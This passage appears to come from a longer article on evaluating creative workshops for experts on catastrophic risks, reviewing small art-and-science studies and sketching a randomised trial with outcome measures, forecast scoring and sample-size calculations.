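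An experiment at an exhibition in Athens in 2022 came closer to examining what experts think. Four scientists looked at art about weather and climate, interviewed the artists, discussed the work in pairs and wrote responses. *Scientists as specialist audience for art that addresses climate change* (2024) reports that the scientists gained new insights. Four people is a very small sample, but written responses are more useful than mood ratings because other climate scientists can judge whether the insights in them are new and correct.

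Scientists can also enjoy art without wanting to use it. *Communicating Ecology Through Art* (Curtis, Reid and Ballard, 2012) asked what scientists thought of art as a way to communicate ecology. According to Moula and colleagues, respondents said in about half of 239 responses that the arts had encouraged them to reflect on other ways to communicate science, but in only 24 per cent that they would consider using the arts in future work.

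Moula and colleagues started with 16,508 records and found 16 studies that met their criteria. Most of the studies used small, self-selected groups and evaluated them only in the short term. None appears to have randomly assigned people to art or to something else.

One study in the review did measure beliefs. Eighteen American graduate students, some in fine arts and some in natural resource management, took a field trip to a marine laboratory and answered surveys before and after it. After the trip they had fewer misconceptions about climate change, but they also thought the subject was more controversial among climate scientists than they had before. If they meant the question of whether people are warming the planet, this belief had become less accurate, because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are. Asking only whether the trip had made the students think would not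 have revealed this change.

Conventional training is often evaluated no better, so it would be unfair to hold workshops with acrobats to a higher standard. *Learning from the pandemic* describes seminars and scenario exercises on risk communication for Canadian federal health officials. The organisers surveyed participants the day after the last session, and 34 of them (51 per cent) responded. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and 79 per cent said the seminars had a positive effect on their daily work.

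### Follow-ups after months

No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed experts for months after artists or humourists worked with them on a catastrophic risk. Peters and Samasuwo (2024), in *4 ways to reimagine policy development*, praised all four Wellcome-funded pilots as very memorable and added that "perhaps that's half the battle". Researchers could easily check whether people remember a session by asking them six months later, but nobody appears to have published the results of doing so.

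More follow-up is under way or planned in projects for the general public. Climate Fresk, a workshop on climate science with more than 100,000 volunteer and professional facilitators, has no systematic way to assess its effects, according to UWE Bristol's *How to stop worrying and love climate action with Climate Fresk*. A student and a researcher at the university interviewed a few participants a week after a workshop, and UWE Bristol calls the results mixed. The designers of a virtual-reality flood game plan to question players again after weeks and months and to compare the game with leaflets and physical drills, but they must improve the prototype before the first study can start. Their paper, *A Serious Game for Training Civil Participation in Flood Crisis Management* (2026), describes reliance on immediate tests as a common weakness of research on such training.

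*Assessing the effectiveness of the one paleopathology workshop* shows that a long follow-up needn't be expensive. The workshop was for scientists who study disease in ancient remains. Thirty of its 35 participants answered a survey at the end, in August 2024, and 26 of them described new collaborations. A year later the organisers asked which collaborations, grant proposals and papers had resulted from the workshop, and searched for publications and conference talks themselves. The same method would suit a workshop that aims to build a network, as CSER's did in 2022. It would also have been a cheap substitute for the outside evaluation that N Square dropped.

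### A trial that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about whether a creative session improves experts' understanding and whether any improvement lasts. A randomised trial could test both.

Suppose the subject is a giant volcanic eruption that ruins harvests around the world. The organisers recruit emergency planners, food-supply analysts and climate scientists who agree in advance to attend either of two sessions, and a computer assigns each person to one. In the creative session, participants play a game made with a professional designer. In the conventional session, participants work through a written scenario with the same facts, the same specialists to question and the same amount of time. The conventional session has to be good too, because if it is dull, the creative session could get better results for that reason and not because of the game.

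Both groups need the same debriefing, because if only the creative group gets time to reflect, evaluators could credit the game with the effects of a good discussion. Reflection made a difference in an experiment where researchers showed members of the public either a graph of carbon dioxide in the air or a painting by Diane Burko that incorporates that graph. Sutton reports that people found the painting as credible and memorable as the graph, and that it gave them stronger positive emotions. According to Hyperallergic's *Can Art Change Attitudes Toward Climate Change?*, people on both political sides also moved towards the middle in how relevant they thought climate change was, but only when the researchers asked them to reflect on the artwork.

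Participants would answer the same questions before the session, straight after it and six months later:

1. **Questions with checkable answers.** These should test reasoning, for example about how a ban on exports in one country affects prices elsewhere. Specialists who haven't seen the game should write them, so that the game can't simply teach the answers.
2. **Probability estimates.** Participants give the chance of a worldwide grain shortage in the next ten years, and separately the chance of one caused by an eruption. A higher figure for the second would reveal the conjunction fallacy. They also estimate the chance of a catastrophe that neither session mentions, in case a vivid story about one danger makes people neglect another.
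3. **Short-term forecasts.** Participants predict events that will have happened or not by the follow-up, such as a new export ban by a major grain producer.
4. **Emotions.** The Climate Centre's ten questions would do. They would show whether people who became calmer also lowered their estimates.

Evaluators can score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. These scores show whether a session has left people better or worse at judging events related to extinction, but not who is right about extinction itself.

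After six months, the organisers would also collect plans, papers and research proposals that participants had written since the workshop. Assessors who don't know who attended which session would look for changes in reasoning, such as a participant including a causal link they had previously left out.

The organisers should name one main outcome before they start, perhaps the score on the checkable questions at six months. If they test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

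Supporters could reasonably object that averages miss the most valuable results. A game that gives one volcanologist a brilliant idea and bores everyone else may be worth more than a seminar that teaches everyone a little. The trial should therefore also ask each participant for their best new idea about the risk, and have outside specialists judge the ideas without knowing which group each came from.

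### How many people it would take

A difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups would be modest but useful. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive if there is no difference, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The trial needs about 350 people in all. If the true difference is only 0.2 standard deviations, it needs about 390 in each group.

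A survey of one group before and after a session needs fewer people than a comparison of two groups, because it compares each person with themselves. With n people, the smallest change it can reliably detect is (1.96 + 0.84) / √n standard deviations of the change scores (each person's second answer minus their first). That is about 0.43 for the 42 players with paired surveys in the tipping-point study and about 0.26 for the Climate Centre's 118. The Climate Centre had enough people to detect fairly small changes in mood, but adding more could not have made up for the lack of a comparison group.

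Three complications affect the figure of 175 per group:

- **Earlier answers help.** If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answers roughly halves the number needed, to about 90 per group.
- **People in the same session influence one another.** They hear the same jokes and see the same dice. If 5 per cent of the variation in answers comes from which session people attended, and 20 people complete each session, the number needed almost doubles. It is then back to about 175 per group, or nine sessions of each kind.
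- **People drop out.** At the Harvard event on AI, 129 people answered the first survey, and Kestin and Soares could match only 89 of them, or 69 per cent, to a second survey the same evening. At that rate, the organisers would have to recruit about 250 people per group, and six months is much longer than an evening.

Five hundred specialists are hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey about AI reported the views of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*), and they only had to fill in a survey, while a workshop takes an afternoon.

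No single workshop could run this trial, but several organisations could share it. The Climate Centre reached three times as many people in six months of 2023, though most were not specialists in one risk. If organisers agreed on a common set of questions and chose at random which version of each session to run, they could pool their results over a few years. A single workshop could start by asking participants a few probability questions before and after. Kestin and Soares did this at a public lecture with a four-question survey and a QR code.
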